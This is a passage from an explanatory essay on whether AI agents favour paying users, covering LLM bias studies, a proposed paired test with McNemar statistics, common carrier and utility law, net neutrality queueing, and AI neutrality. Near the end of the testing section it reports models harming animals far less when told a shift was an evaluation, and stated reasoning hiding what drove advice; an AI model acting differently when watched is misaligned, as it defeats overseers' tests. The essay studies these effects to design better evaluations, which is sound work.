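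### Clues about who can pay

An agent can respond to how much money a person seems to have without being told who pays. A person's spelling, address or job may hint at what they can afford, and models pick up such hints. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. Some questions were about whether a symptom called for medical attention, and a doctor had checked that the right answer did not depend on who was asking.

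Llama 3 still responded differently to Black and White users on just under half of the medical questions, and on the whole was more likely to tell Black users to seek care. Models suggested lower starting salaries to users who were not White when they asked how much to request. The figures for medical and legal questions are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Kearney and colleagues chose the questions on which each model was least certain. People from different groups may also have been discussing different topics beforehand, so their writing style may not explain the whole effect.

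None of this proves that a model infers ability to pay, let alone that it gives poor people less care. Studies that vary patients' income or social status disagree about who benefits. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gave three models the same symptoms with different signs of social status and found that the urgency of their advice shifted in a protective direction, which the paper attributes to assumptions about patients' access to care. A larger study by Omar and colleagues, as summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and found that the models recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for patients with high incomes.

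Models split in a similar way over scarce goods. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) had models decide who should receive goods such as paywalled articles and unpublished data. GPT, Gemini and Claude favoured people from low-income countries, while smaller open versions of Gemma and Llama favoured people from the Global North, regardless of their country's income.

Health insurance is the closest thing to a payment label in any of these experiments. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* changed patients' personal details in medical cases and asked three Chinese models for a diagnosis. In 16 comparisons, changing one detail moved the chance that the model listed the experts' preferred diagnosis by more than ten percentage points. Two of these comparisons changed insurance status, two changed income, five changed sex and five changed ethnicity. But insurance pays for medical care,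 not for the AI, and the patient is the person the model is helping, so these results don't show what an agent would do to a stranger.

### A test with a payment label

A better test would use pairs of scenarios that are identical except for whether the person harmed is a paying customer. Suppose Ana's boiler has broken down and she wants a plumber this evening. Ben, a stranger, has provisionally reserved the last slot, but Ana's agent can take it by confirming first. Ben would then spend a cold night without heating. His record shows that he has a paid account with the company behind Ana's app in one version, and a free account in the other. He is a third party in both, since the agent is acting for Ana.

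The test should compare a paid account with a free one. Comparing a subscriber with a complete outsider would not show whether the agent favours Ben because he pays or because he is a fellow user. Adding a third version, in which he has no account, would separate the two effects. The stakes should also be a real harm, such as a night without heating. If the label only affected how quickly Ben's own assistant replied, the test would measure service priority, which people expect from a subscription.

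Now suppose researchers run 1,000 pairs, with different people and different harms. In 910 of them the agent makes the same choice in both versions. In 60 it spares the third party only when he pays, and in 30 it spares him only when he doesn't. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, sets aside the 910 pairs and asks whether the other 90 lean further to one side than chance would explain. If the label had no effect, each of the 90 would be like a coin toss, and about 45 should fall on each side. The statistic is

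(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

and a value that large would come up by chance only about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002). The label almost certainly matters. Its net effect is 30 decisions in 1,000, or 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 5.

*Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing* (2026) applied the method to language models, using questions written in standard English and in other varieties. It found that the most capable model tested was significantly less accurate when the same questions were written in African American or Indian English.

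The sum is only valid if the pairs are independent. Fifty scenarios run twenty times each are not 1,000 independent observations, which is why Brazilek and colleagues counted each shift on the farm as one observation rather than each animal. Models also sometimes answer the same prompt differently, and running every version twice would show how many of the 90 changes come from that alone.

A 3-point effect can come from an agent that discounts non-payers' harm by much more than 3% because, as with the robotaxi, a discount changes only the closer choices. If the agent gives paying third parties full weight and everyone else half, the label changes the decision only when the stranger's loss is between one and two times Ana's gain. If most scenarios fall outside that range, even a heavy discount will change very few decisions.

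Researchers could measure the weight itself by varying the stakes until the agent switches. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) did something like this for an assistant's own user. It offered money in return for a delay and found the sum at which the assistant was as likely to accept as to refuse. For an hour's wait, the sum was about €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and about €11 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Doing the same for third parties would measure the discount. If an agent required €10 to make a paying stranger wait an hour, but only €5 to make a non-paying one wait, its harm weight for the non-payer would be half that for the payer. The figures might not be stable, however. GPT-4o's price for an hour of the user's time fell from €5.32 to €2.49 when the request was in the first person.

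### What the test could miss

An agent might ignore the word "paid" and still respond to signs that a customer pays. A real agent may never see Ben's account type, but it may see his postcode or the way he writes. Researchers would need extra pairs that vary only those clues, and would have to test each model separately. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, all three models responded to an explicit statement of the patient's status, but only Gemini Flash responded reliably to a ZIP code. Averaging over models can hide the problem. *PowerBench* (2026) measured how often models refuse requests that would shift power when the requests are written in eight different languages. Individual models had large biases, but in different directions, and the average refusal rates for the languages were within 5 percentage points of each other.

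An agent's stated reasons are also an unreliable guide to what influenced its advice. In the triage study, the models' stated reasoning mostly did not mention the patient's status, even when that status had changed the advice. Telling the models not to be biased did not remove the effect.

A more serious gap is that these tests can miss rare but severe harms. If the label changed no decisions in 1,000 pairs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 in every million decisions. McNemar's test also weights every change equally. If the 60 changes in the payer's favour all involved restaurant tables and the 30 against involved ambulances, the statistic would still be 10, even though payers would have been worse off overall. Researchers should therefore report severe cases separately and run many more of them.

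Finally, a model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. In the tractor experiment, Sonnet 5 drove over 19% of animals under the usual briefing, 10% when told that the shift was an evaluation, and 0.6% when told that the treatment of animals would count towards the score. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate hardly changed when it was told that the shift was an evaluation, but it also fell below 1% when the model was told what the score included. A prominent line stating whether Ben pays could also reveal the purpose of the test. It would be safer to put the account type where an agent would normally find it, in a customer record among a dozen other fields, and to build the scenarios from tasks that people have really given their agents.

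## What does common carrier and public utility law require, and whom does it protect?

Tests can show whether an agent favours people who pay, but not how much favouritism is acceptable. Courts have worked on that question for centuries, in cases about inns, railways, telephones and power companies. A common carrier, such as a railway or a telephone company, must serve everyone who applies, on reasonable terms. A public utility supplies an essential service, such as water or electricity, and the state regulates its prices and its duty to serve. Both can usually charge more for a better service. Judges have sometimes held that they owe nothing to people who are not their customers.

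### From ferries to telephones

In 1348 an English ferryman overloaded his boat with horses, and a mare he had agreed to carry across the Humber died. The court held him liable, even though the mare's owner had no sealed contract to sue on and the king's courts otherwise heard only complaints of wrongs done by force. *Off the Rails*, Ray's history of common carrier law, says the case made it possible to sue surgeons, smiths and carpenters who took on a job and did it badly. Later judges stopped requiring a specific promise from people whose regular business was serving the public. They treated an innkeeper, for example, as having promised every customer to take care by opening for business.

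Innkeepers and carriers also had to accept customers they might have preferred to turn away. In 1694 an English court held a carrier liable for refusing to carry goods, and compared him to an innkeeper refusing a guest. In *Rex v. Ivens* (1835), an innkeeper had shut out a man who arrived after midnight on a Sunday. The judge ruled that the late hour was no excuse, because that is when a traveller needs an inn most. The duty therefore protected anyone who might seek service, but not third parties such as neighbours whom the guests kept awake.

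In 1892, the U.S. Supreme Court found that the common law had required little more of railways than charging reasonable prices and carrying goods in the order they reached the station. Courts had disagreed about whether railways also had to charge everyone the same price, and that requirement came later.

In the 1870s, Illinois capped what Chicago's grain elevators could charge to store farmers' crops. Munn, who owned one, argued that the state had deprived him of property without due process. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in *Munn v. Illinois* by seven votes to two in March 1877, according to Oxford University Press. The majority relied on the long custom of regulating ferries, carriers, bakers, millers and innkeepers, and on the seventeenth-century English judge Lord Hale's idea that property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private.

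Railways were a bigger problem than grain elevators. The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* explains that many had no competition on short routes, and that they gave rebates to large shippers but not to farmers, who sent too little freight to qualify. Congress responded in 1887 by requiring reasonable rates and banning "unjust discrimination", which meant charging customers different prices for a similar service under similar conditions. It also banned undue preference for any person, company, place or type of traffic. Railways had to print their prices in large type and keep copies at every station, and people who lost money because a railway broke the rules could sue for damages.

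Congress used the act as a model for the Communications Act of 1934, which covered telephone companies. Section 201 requires their charges and practices to be just and reasonable. Section 202(a), under the U.S. Code heading *Discriminations and preferences*, forbids unjust or unreasonable discrimination in charges, practices, facilities or services for "like communication service".

### Three questions about unequal treatment

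Carriers may treat customers differently if they have a good enough reason. To decide whether a carrier has broken section 202(a), American courts ask three questions, which Ginsburg (1993), in *The Competitive Telecommunications Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, set out in a dispute over AT&T's packages for large companies:

1. Are the services alike?
2. If they are, does the carrier charge different prices for them?
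3. If it does, is the difference reasonable?

Services are alike if customers see them as doing the same job and would choose between them on price alone. The carrier cannot use the price difference as proof that the services differ, because that would justify any discount. Giving one customer more service for the same money also counts as a difference in price.

A higher fare for first-class train travel might pass at the first question. First-class passengers reach Pittsburgh at the same time as everyone else on the train, but they are usually choosing a wider seat or a quieter carriage, not just a price. If that makes first class a different service, its price can differ too, just as an apple does not have to cost the same as an orange in Ginsburg's comparison.

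A stricter judge might reply that the wider seat is only a bonus. AT&T's packages included network monitoring, and the court held that this didn't make the service different because it was purely a benefit to the customer. But the railway would still have a good answer to the third question, because first-class passengers pay for the extra space and anyone can buy the ticket. Free upgrades for a few of the chairman's friends would be harder to justify.

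The Supreme Court considered a bulk discount in *ICC v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad* (1892). The railway charged a single passenger about three cents a mile, but parties of ten or more on one ticket paid two cents a mile per person. On a 300-mile journey, a lone traveller would pay $9 and each member of an opera company $6. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which enforced the 1887 act, had ordered the railway to stop offering the group rate.

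The Court sided with the railway. It reasoned that anyone can sell more cheaply wholesale than retail, and that carrying ten people on one ticket is not the same service as carrying one. It also noted that the railway had posted the price and offered it to the general public. A group ticket sold only to theatre companies would have looked much more like an undue preference.

Under the modern test, the railway would probably have to defend its discount at the third question, because a carrier's savings no longer count as evidence that two services are different. AT&T's packages passed at the first question because they had a real drawback, which made them a different product rather than the same product at a lower price. Companies that bought a package gave up control over how AT&T provided the service, including whether it used satellite links, and some customers turned the package down because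 of this.

A secret rebate is the easiest case. Suppose two grain dealers in the same town each send a wagonload of wheat to Chicago on the same day. Both pay the posted price of $20, but the railway secretly returns $5 to the larger dealer, who therefore pays $15 for the same service. The railway's only reason is to keep an important customer happy. If it had wanted to reward volume, it could have posted a volume discount.

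Congress explicitly banned rebates in 1887, but railways kept paying them, so the Elkins Act of 1903 made any departure from the posted price a crime. The railways themselves had sponsored the act. Gordon explains in *Elkins Act 32 Stat. 847 (1903)* that it saved them money and protected them from the demands of the trusts, the giant companies of the time.

Courts are more tolerant of unadvertised deals when customers can easily switch providers. Randolph (2003), in *Jacqueline Orloff v. Federal Communications Commission and United States of America*, considered Verizon's mobile phone business in Cleveland, where salespeople could offer free minutes or a cheaper phone to anyone who haggled. Orloff, a former customer who had won several of these deals, complained that similar customers had received different ones. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications,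 no longer required mobile companies to file their prices. It accepted that Verizon had treated similar customers differently, but found the practice reasonable in a market with five competing networks, and the court agreed.

Verizon still had duties as a carrier. For example, it could not refuse to serve people of a particular race or income bracket. The FCC also said that section 202 might apply differently if competition were weak, or if a company favoured city customers over rural ones who had little choice of provider.

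### When customers compete with each other

If these rules applied to the company behind Ana's assistant, it could sell a faster agent for a higher monthly fee, as long as anyone could buy one on the same terms. It could probably offer a discount to an employer that bought 500 subscriptions. It would have much more trouble defending a secret deal that gave one property firm faster agents at the ordinary price because the firm's owner was a friend.

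But cheap train tickets differ from fast agents because they leave other passengers no worse off. The opera company's lower fare did not harm the lone traveller to Pittsburgh. A Scottish court had made the same point about a passenger from a station between Edinburgh and Glasgow, whose only grievance was that people travelling the whole way paid less than he did.

Freight is different because shippers compete with each other. In another British case, a railway charged coal merchants in Peterborough less than those in Ipswich so that the Peterborough merchants could compete with them. The court ordered the railway to stop. In 1892 the U.S. Supreme Court warned that even a bulk discount open to every shipper could be unjust if it was steep enough to let large dealers drive small ones out of the market.

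Two customers with agents may be more like coal merchants than passengers. If Ana and Ben use the same app and both want the last table on Friday, Ana's faster agent gets it at Ben's expense. He would be complaining about losing the table rather than about her getting a bargain. A regulator who took the Supreme Court's warning seriously could therefore object to a premium tier that left ordinary subscribers with almost no chance of getting a table, even if anyone was free to buy the upgrade.

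Suppose the couple who wanted the table don't use the app at all. They haven't asked the company for anything, so it has neither refused to serve them nor overcharged them. The nondiscrimination rules cover how a company treats one customer compared with another, so the couple would have to rely on some other law.

### Extra care for passengers

In injury cases, American courts traditionally did favour the carrier's customers. Railways had to take the "utmost care" of their passengers, but owed people outside the train only the reasonable care that everyone owes to others. *Bethel v. New York City Transit Authority* (Levine, 1998) traces the higher standard to the early years of steam railways, when accidents were common. Judges justified it mainly on the grounds that the machines were exceptionally dangerous and that passengers depended entirely on the railway for their safety.

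In June 1989, Bethel boarded a bus in Manhattan and sat opposite the rear door, on a seat that folded up to make room for a wheelchair. The seat collapsed, and he badly injured his back. The bus company's records showed a repair to a "Lift Wheelchair" 11 days earlier, and Bethel argued that a proper inspection would have found the fault. The trial judge told the jury that the company owed him the highest degree of care that human prudence and foresight could suggest, and the jury found in his favour.

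New York's highest court ordered a new trial and abandoned the special standard. Levine explains that reasonable care is flexible enough to replace it, since a sensible person is more careful when the danger is greater or when someone depends on them. Buses and trains had also become at least as safe as private travel. Since 1998, carriers in New York have owed passengers reasonable care under the circumstances, the same standard that already applied to everyone else.

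Even under the old rule, protecting passengers did not mean putting people in the street at greater risk. The railway itself paid for better track and sounder carriages. When a bus company tightens the bolts on a seat, pedestrians are no worse off, and when it repairs the brakes, they are safer too.

But when a driver has to choose between two people, extra care for one can mean less for the other. In the harm-weight formula, only the ratio between the two weights affects the choice. A robotaxi that counts its passenger's injuries twice and a cyclist's once will make the same decisions as one that counts the passenger's injuries once and the cyclist's at half. The cyclist faces the same risk in both cases, even though the first robotaxi's company could truthfully say that it had never reduced anyone's weight.

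New York's old rule largely avoided this problem, though apparently not by design. It held carriers to the highest standard of care only for the track, the vehicles and dangerous equipment. Passengers were owed ordinary care in how employees drove and in accidents on station platforms. Levine calls these results anomalous, because a passenger's protection depended on whether a defective seat or a careless driver had caused the injury. But the rule also kept the extra duty from applying to the driver's choices, where a passenger's safety is most likely to conflict with a pedestrian's.

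### When a utility fails

Payment has made the most difference to accident victims in cases involving utilities. In *Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a company had contracted with the city of Rensselaer to supply its water, including the water for fire hydrants. A warehouse caught fire, and its owner sued, claiming the company had carelessly failed to keep enough pressure in the hydrants. The contract was with the city, and the New York Court of Appeals decided that the company owed the warehouse owner nothing.

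Judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote the opinion, distinguished between withholding a benefit and launching "a force or instrument of harm". The water company had not started the fire. At worst, it had failed to help put the fire out, and only the city had bought that help. If one of the company's pipes had burst and flooded the warehouse, the owner's lack of a contract would have mattered much less, because the company's water would have done the damage.

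The distinction is a legal answer to the baseline problem. The test is whether the company left the stranger worse off than if it had done nothing. Cardozo thought that without some limit, a contract with a city would create duties to an indefinite number of people. The distinction can still seem arbitrary, since the warehouse burns down either way if the hydrants are dry. A city that relies on one company for its water may also have given up the chance to arrange something else.

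New York's courts still use this line, with two additions. New York Court of Appeals' *Espinal v Melville Contrs* (2002) lists three situations in which a contractor may owe a duty of care to outsiders:

- The contractor's carelessness launches a force or instrument of harm.
- The outsider relies on the contractor to keep doing the job, and suffers for it.
- The contractor has completely taken over someone else's duty to keep a place safe.

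An example of the third is a company that did so much of a hospital's maintenance that it displaced the hospital in that role. By the same reasoning, an operator whose agent took over all of a landlord's safety checks might owe the tenants a duty, even though only the landlord paid for the agent.

The first situation can also apply to an electricity company. The New York Appellate Digest describes a case in which a man working on a roof touched a wire and died. His side alleged that Con Edison, New York's electricity company, had authorised an unsafe connection between its lines and the house. The court rejected the argument that Con Edison owed him no duty, even though he was there only to work on the roof. The case concerned a danger the company had allegedly helped to create, not a failure to deliver a service.

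Julius Strauss's case is the hardest one for anyone who thinks payment should be irrelevant to injuries. In July 1977, a failure at Con Edison left most of New York City without power for 25 hours. Strauss, who was 77, lived in a Queens apartment that got its water from an electric pump. On the second day he went to the basement for water and fell on the dark, defective stairs. He had a contract with Con Edison for electricity in his apartment, but his landlord had the contract for electricity on the stairs.

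A jury in another case had already found Con Edison grossly negligent. An employee, for example, had not followed instructions to reduce the load after lightning hit the system. Strauss still lost, by five votes to two. Kaye (1985), in *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co*, accepted that his injury might have been foreseeable but said that courts must keep liability within controllable limits. If a tenant could sue over a fall on the stairs, so could guests, delivery workers and customers in darkened shops, in a city of several million people. She therefore limited Con Edison's liability to people who had a contract with it.

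Whether Strauss counted as a customer therefore depended on where he fell. Con Edison's customers could sue for gross negligence, so he would have had a much better claim if he had fallen in his own kitchen. The court did not decide whether someone who fell at home could sue if their spouse paid the bill.

Judge Meyer, dissenting, found it perverse that a company should be liable for less because it had injured more people. He would have made Con Edison prove that paying the victims would cripple it, since it might be able to cover the cost by raising its rates or cutting its shareholders' returns. The state already let bystanders sue the makers of defective products, who can spread the cost in a similar way. Kaye thought the consequences of a citywide blackout were obvious enough without a hearing.

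The majority was concerned about the total bill, and did not say that a non-customer's broken hip matters less than a customer's. But a company that considers only its own bill may still act as though some injuries don't matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that a $6 million upgrade would prevent a blackout that would otherwise cause $4 million in injuries to people who can sue and $5 million to people who can't. The upgrade is worth buying for the city, which would avoid $9 million in injuries, but not for the company, which would avoid only $4 million in liability. Unless a regulator orders the upgrade, the liability rule affects the company's decision in the same way as giving people who can't sue a harm weight of zero.

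An AI agent could fall on either side of Cardozo's line. Suppose Ana pays for an agent that reorders her father's heart medicine each month. If the service goes down for a week and he runs out, the operator has withheld a benefit, and a court could follow Strauss's case and say that only Ana had a contract. Her father might reply that he had relied on the agent, which is the second situation on the court's list. If the agent orders the wrong drug and he takes it, the operator looks much more like someone who has launched a harm. Because agents take actions, many of the injuries they cause will be of this second kind. In those cases, Moch and Strauss would give little support to an operator that argued it owed no duty to people who hadn't paid.

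### Is an AI company a carrier?

Whether the nondiscrimination rules apply to AI depends on what makes a business a common carrier, and legal scholars dispute whether that question has a general answer. The dispute became more urgent in 2021, when Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large social media platforms from removing certain users or posts. The states defended the laws partly as regulation of common carriers. Two federal appeals courts disagreed about the laws. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts and did not discuss common carriers in its majority opinion.

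Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, argues that no general law of common carriage exists. American lawmakers wrote separate rules for the telegraph, the telephone, radio, cable television and the internet, each to solve the problems of its time. Building on work by the legal scholar Christopher Yoo, Reid examines the features that are supposed to identify a carrier. The phrase "affected with a public interest" could describe almost any business. Operating in transport or communications doesn't reliably identify a carrier either, because broadcasters and cable companies are not common carriers, and the government has removed many of the old rules from airlines, railways and trucking.

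A third supposed sign of a carrier is that it "holds itself out" as serving everyone. Reid objects that a company can avoid meeting this test by changing its terms. Judges have also drawn opposite conclusions from similar terms. In the Texas case, Judge Oldham thought that platforms were open to all because every user had to accept the same conditions. The court in the Florida case thought that platforms were not open to all, because they enforced their conditions by deciding individually what to publish.

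Market power is another popular test for common carrier status, but Verizon had no market power in Cleveland and was still a common carrier, because Congress had put mobile companies in that category. Reid concludes that calling a business a common carrier usually does little more than announce an intention to regulate it.

Ray agrees that the modern law is confused, but thinks the doctrine was coherent until the Supreme Court distorted it in *Munn*. He says the earlier doctrine covered two kinds of carrier. The first offered to carry people or physical goods for the general public, and owed special duties because travellers and shippers were vulnerable. The second had accepted a privilege from the state, such as a legal monopoly, public funding, or the power to take private land for its lines, and owed the public something in return. Ray objects that *Munn* extended these duties to businesses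 merely because the public had an interest in what they did.

Applying Ray's tests to AI is fairly straightforward:

| Business | Carries people or goods for the public? | Uses a privilege from the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi service open to everyone | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Delivery robots for hire | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Ana's assistant app | No | Probably not |
| Developer of the underlying model | No | Only if it has, for example, a legal monopoly or public funding |

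The assistant carries messages, as telegraph companies did, but the Supreme Court decided that those companies were not carriers of other people's property in the old sense. They belonged to Ray's second group because they had used the state's power to take land for their wires. An app that sends Ana's emails over somebody else's network has received no such help from the state. A developer that received public money for its data centres would be a closer case, though it is unclear how much money would be enough.

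Ray's approach would let customers know where they stood. Someone whom a common carrier wrongly turns away can sue without waiting for a new law. But an AI service could become as hard to live without as the telephone and still owe no duty to serve, because it doesn't lay cables or carry parcels. Under Reid's approach, lawmakers would write rules for particular problems, such as secret favours for large customers. That would suit AI better, since the old categories separate a robotaxi from an assistant for reasons that have little to do with favouritism. But customers would have no protection until lawmakers passed a rule.

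Usage policies would cause disputes under either approach. The Supreme Court has described a carrier as a business that does not decide case by case whether and on what terms to deal with people. AI developers want their models to refuse some requests, and whether a model refuses often depends on the details of the request. Judges could disagree about whether a developer serves everyone who follows its rules or chooses its customers' tasks one at a time, as the judges did about social media.

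An agent at work resembles a carrier even less than the company that sells it does. A railway is supposed to treat two grain dealers alike, but Ana's agent is supposed to take her side. A duty to serve anyone who asks could require the company to sell Ben an agent as good as Ana's, but it would not govern how her agent treats him.

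## What does the dispute over paid priority on the internet show?

Paid prioritization means moving some internet traffic ahead of other traffic in return for payment. Suppose two companies stream films to Comcast internet customers, and one pays Comcast to carry its films first whenever the lines are busy. Its viewers get a smooth picture, while the other company's picture may freeze. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should not make deals like this, and should not block or slow down lawful websites and apps.

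Net neutrality allows a provider to sell faster connections. A household can pay extra for a line that speeds up everything it does online, just as Ana can pay extra for a faster agent. The dispute is about whether the provider may also charge websites to have their traffic delivered ahead of other websites' traffic.

### Ten years of reversals

The FCC banned paid prioritization in 2015. An earlier set of neutrality rules had failed in January 2014, when an appeals court ruled that the FCC could not impose a common carrier's duties on companies it had not classified as common carriers. In 2015 the FCC therefore classified broadband as a telecommunications service, which made the providers common carriers under the Communications Act of 1934. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC at the time of the ban, recalls in Brookings' *AI makes the fight for net neutrality even more important* (2024) that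 Verizon's lawyer told the judges in the earlier case that the company would be exploring paid priority deals if the rules were not in place.

The FCC repealed its ban on paid priority in 2017 and restored it in April 2024. On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the restored rules. The Desk's *Sixth Circuit appeals court strikes down FCC's net neutrality rules* (2025) describes those rules as barring premium "fast lanes".

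The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains why the rules could change so often. When a statute was unclear, judges used to accept any reasonable reading by the agency in charge, so the same appeals court upheld both the 2015 ban and the 2017 repeal. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 and told judges to find the best reading themselves. The Sixth Circuit then decided that broadband is an "information service" because it gives people the capability to retrieve and use information. The FCC has little power over information services. The court was interpreting a definition and did not decide whether fast lanes hurt anyone, and Congress could bring the ban back by amending the act.

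### The rules that remain

Without a federal ban, states can set their own rules. California, Washington and New York had already done so by the time of the ruling. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FCC probably cannot override these rules, because appeals courts have said that it may not displace state rules where it has no authority to regulate.

A California law passed in 2018 forbids internet providers from charging websites for faster delivery. Van Schewick (2026) reports in *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* that AT&T and Verizon stopped exempting their own video apps from customers' data limits as soon as the state could enforce the law.

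In 2026 the federal government tried to stop California from enforcing this law. It offered the state $1.42 billion to connect about 270,000 homes and businesses. In return, California would not enforce its net neutrality, affordability and public safety rules against any provider that received any of the money. The condition would last 14 years and cover everything those providers sell in the state, not only the new lines. Van Schewick, who supports the California law, says the condition would shield three of the four major home-internet companies and two of the three major wireless carriers.

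California accepted the money in early November but disputes the condition, according to Johnson's *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (2026). The state wrote to the Commerce Department that the terms were vague and did not override its laws, but Neenan's *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was not persuaded. The federal agency that awards the money maintains that its terms still control, according to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026). California still bans paid priority, but it may be unable to enforce the ban against the companies best placed to sell priority.

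Since 2015, the European Union has had a single set of rules on open internet access, which requires providers to treat all traffic equally, whoever sends or receives it. Providers may manage types of traffic differently if those types have different technical needs, but not for commercial reasons. They may also offer specialised services that need a guaranteed quality, but only if the network has enough capacity to carry them in addition to ordinary internet access and ordinary users do not get a worse service. These conditions matter because giving one person's traffic priority on a busy network delays someone else's.

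### What priority costs everyone else

In a simple model, a server handles one request at a time. Requests arrive at random, each takes one minute on average, and the server is busy 80% of the time. If the server takes requests in order of arrival, they wait an average of 4 minutes before starting. If the company sells priority, paying users' requests go ahead of all others in line but do not interrupt a request that has already started.

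| Share of users who buy priority | Wait with priority | Wait without | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| A quarter | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Three quarters | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Everyone | 4 minutes | | 4 minutes |

The figures for a quarter are easy to check. A new arrival finds the server busy 80% of the time. In the standard version of this model, a request in progress has an average of one minute left, however long it has already been running, so finishing it costs each new arrival 0.8 minutes on average. Paying users arrive at a rate of 0.2 a minute. If their average wait is P minutes, a newcomer with priority finds 0.2 × P of them already in line, each needing a minute:

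P = 0.8 + 0.2P, so P = 1

An ordinary user, whose average wait is N, has to wait for the request in progress, for the paying users in line and for the ordinary users who came earlier, who arrive at 0.6 a minute. Paying users who arrive during the wait also go ahead:

N = 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.6N + 0.2N, so N = 5

One user in four saves 3 minutes and the other three lose a minute each, so the average stays at 4. The computer scientist Leonard Kleinrock published a general version of this result, known as the conservation law, in 1965. Changing the order of the line cannot change the average wait, provided that the server never sits idle while people are waiting and that the order has nothing to do with how long each request will take. (Doing the shortest jobs first does reduce the average, which is why supermarkets have express tills.)

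In this example, ordinary users always wait five times as long as paying ones, so priority becomes harder to refuse as more people buy it. The first buyer saves about 3 minutes. When nearly everyone has bought priority, the last few people without it wait about 20 minutes, and buying it would save them 16. Once they buy it too, everyone waits 4 minutes, as they did before anyone had priority, but now they all pay.

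Early telegraph companies had a real queue of this kind because they sent messages over a wire one at a time. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (Ramzanali, 2026), given to a Senate subcommittee, describes how they managed it. In 1846 the bylaws of Samuel Morse's company promised to serve customers in order of arrival, "without regard to sex, wealth, or station", with an exception for government messages in great public emergencies. New York wrote the same principle into law two years later, and in 1860 Congress imposed it on the transcontinental telegraph line. One motive was to restrain speculators who profited by getting news before other people. If a merchant's message arrived second, even by a few minutes, it could lose all its value.

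### Would the money pay for more capacity?

Ordinary users need not wait longer if the company spends its income from selling priority on a faster server. In the example, the server would have to be about 4% faster to bring their wait back down to 4 minutes when a quarter of users have priority, and about 16% faster when three quarters do. Any further increase in speed would make their wait shorter than it was before the company sold priority, unless it attracted enough new users to fill the server again.

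Whether ordinary users lose anything at the break-even point depends on what their wait is compared with. They still wait 4 minutes, as they did before the server became 4% faster, but they would wait only about 3.2 minutes if the faster server took all requests in order of arrival.

Internet providers have long argued that they need more ways to earn a return on their networks. In 2005 the head of the telephone company that is now AT&T complained that internet companies wanted to use his "pipes" free after his company had paid to build them. A fee from a film company could help pay for new lines and perhaps hold down household bills. Before the 2024 vote, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce ran advertisements warning that regulation threatened investment in broadband.

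Wheeler replies in his Brookings article that subscribers already pay for the network, and that providers did not act as if the rules deterred them from investing. He cites an analysis by Free Press, a group that campaigns for net neutrality, which found that capital spending by publicly traded providers rose while the 2015 rules were in force and fell after the repeal. Verizon's finance chief told investors in December 2014 that the prospect of the rules did not influence how the company invested. Wheeler admits that total spending has too many causes to prove much about any one of them. The spending figures also cannot show what providers would have built with income from fast lanes, because the rules prevented them from earning it. The figures are still evidence against the warning that neutrality rules would cause investment to collapse.

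Selling priority could discourage a company from adding capacity. If the server in the example were busy only 20% of the time and a quarter of users bought priority, those users would wait about 13 seconds and everyone else about 16. Hardly anyone would pay to save 3 seconds, so a company that depends on selling priority has a reason to keep the line long. A competitor with a shorter line could take its customers, but many households have few providers to choose from.

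There is better evidence that internet providers favour their own businesses than that they sell fast lanes. The FCC found in 2008 that Comcast was slowing BitTorrent, a file-sharing service that people used for video, presumably to protect its cable television business. Sprint slowed Skype, which competed with its phone calls. In a 2019 study that Wheeler cites, researchers found that mobile carriers slowed some video services all day, whether or not the network was busy. No rival website paid to go first in any of these cases. These cases show that providers will treat apps unequally when it suits them, but they don't measure how much harm selling fast lanes would do.

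### Urgent messages

Under the conservation law, every minute of waiting counts equally, but a frozen picture during a medical consultation matters more to people than a delay in downloading a game. This is the best argument for some form of priority, because putting urgent traffic first can reduce the total harm from waiting even when the average wait stays the same.

Suppose that waiting costs one user in four $3 a minute and the others $0.50 a minute. If users are served in order of arrival and wait four minutes on average, four typical users lose a total of $18. If the urgent user gets priority and waits one minute while the others wait five, the total falls to $10.50. But if one of the other three buys priority instead, perhaps because he is richer, the total rises to $20.50. Willingness to pay depends on both how much people need something and how much money they have, so selling priority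 helps only to the extent that the buyers are the people in a hurry.

A network can also give urgent messages priority without charging, as Morse's company did for the government in emergencies and as European providers may do for types of traffic that cannot tolerate delay. Someone then has to decide what is urgent and check that users are telling the truth. Charging for priority avoids that work, but it can fail badly when someone with an urgent need has bought the cheap plan. This happened in 2018, when Verizon slowed a California fire crew's connection during a wildfire.

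### Net neutrality for AI

Companies that build apps on AI models depend on the models' developers much as websites depend on internet providers. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a nondiscrimination rule for these developers. By its figures, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive nearly 90% of what businesses spend on access to models. All three also sell their own apps, so they compete with some of their customers.

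The main example is Windsurf, a startup whose coding agent relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose access to some Claude models within five days. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI, and a spokesperson said the company was saving capacity for lasting partnerships. Anthropic had by then begun selling its own coding agent, Claude Code, which gave it a second reason to cut off Windsurf, a competitor.

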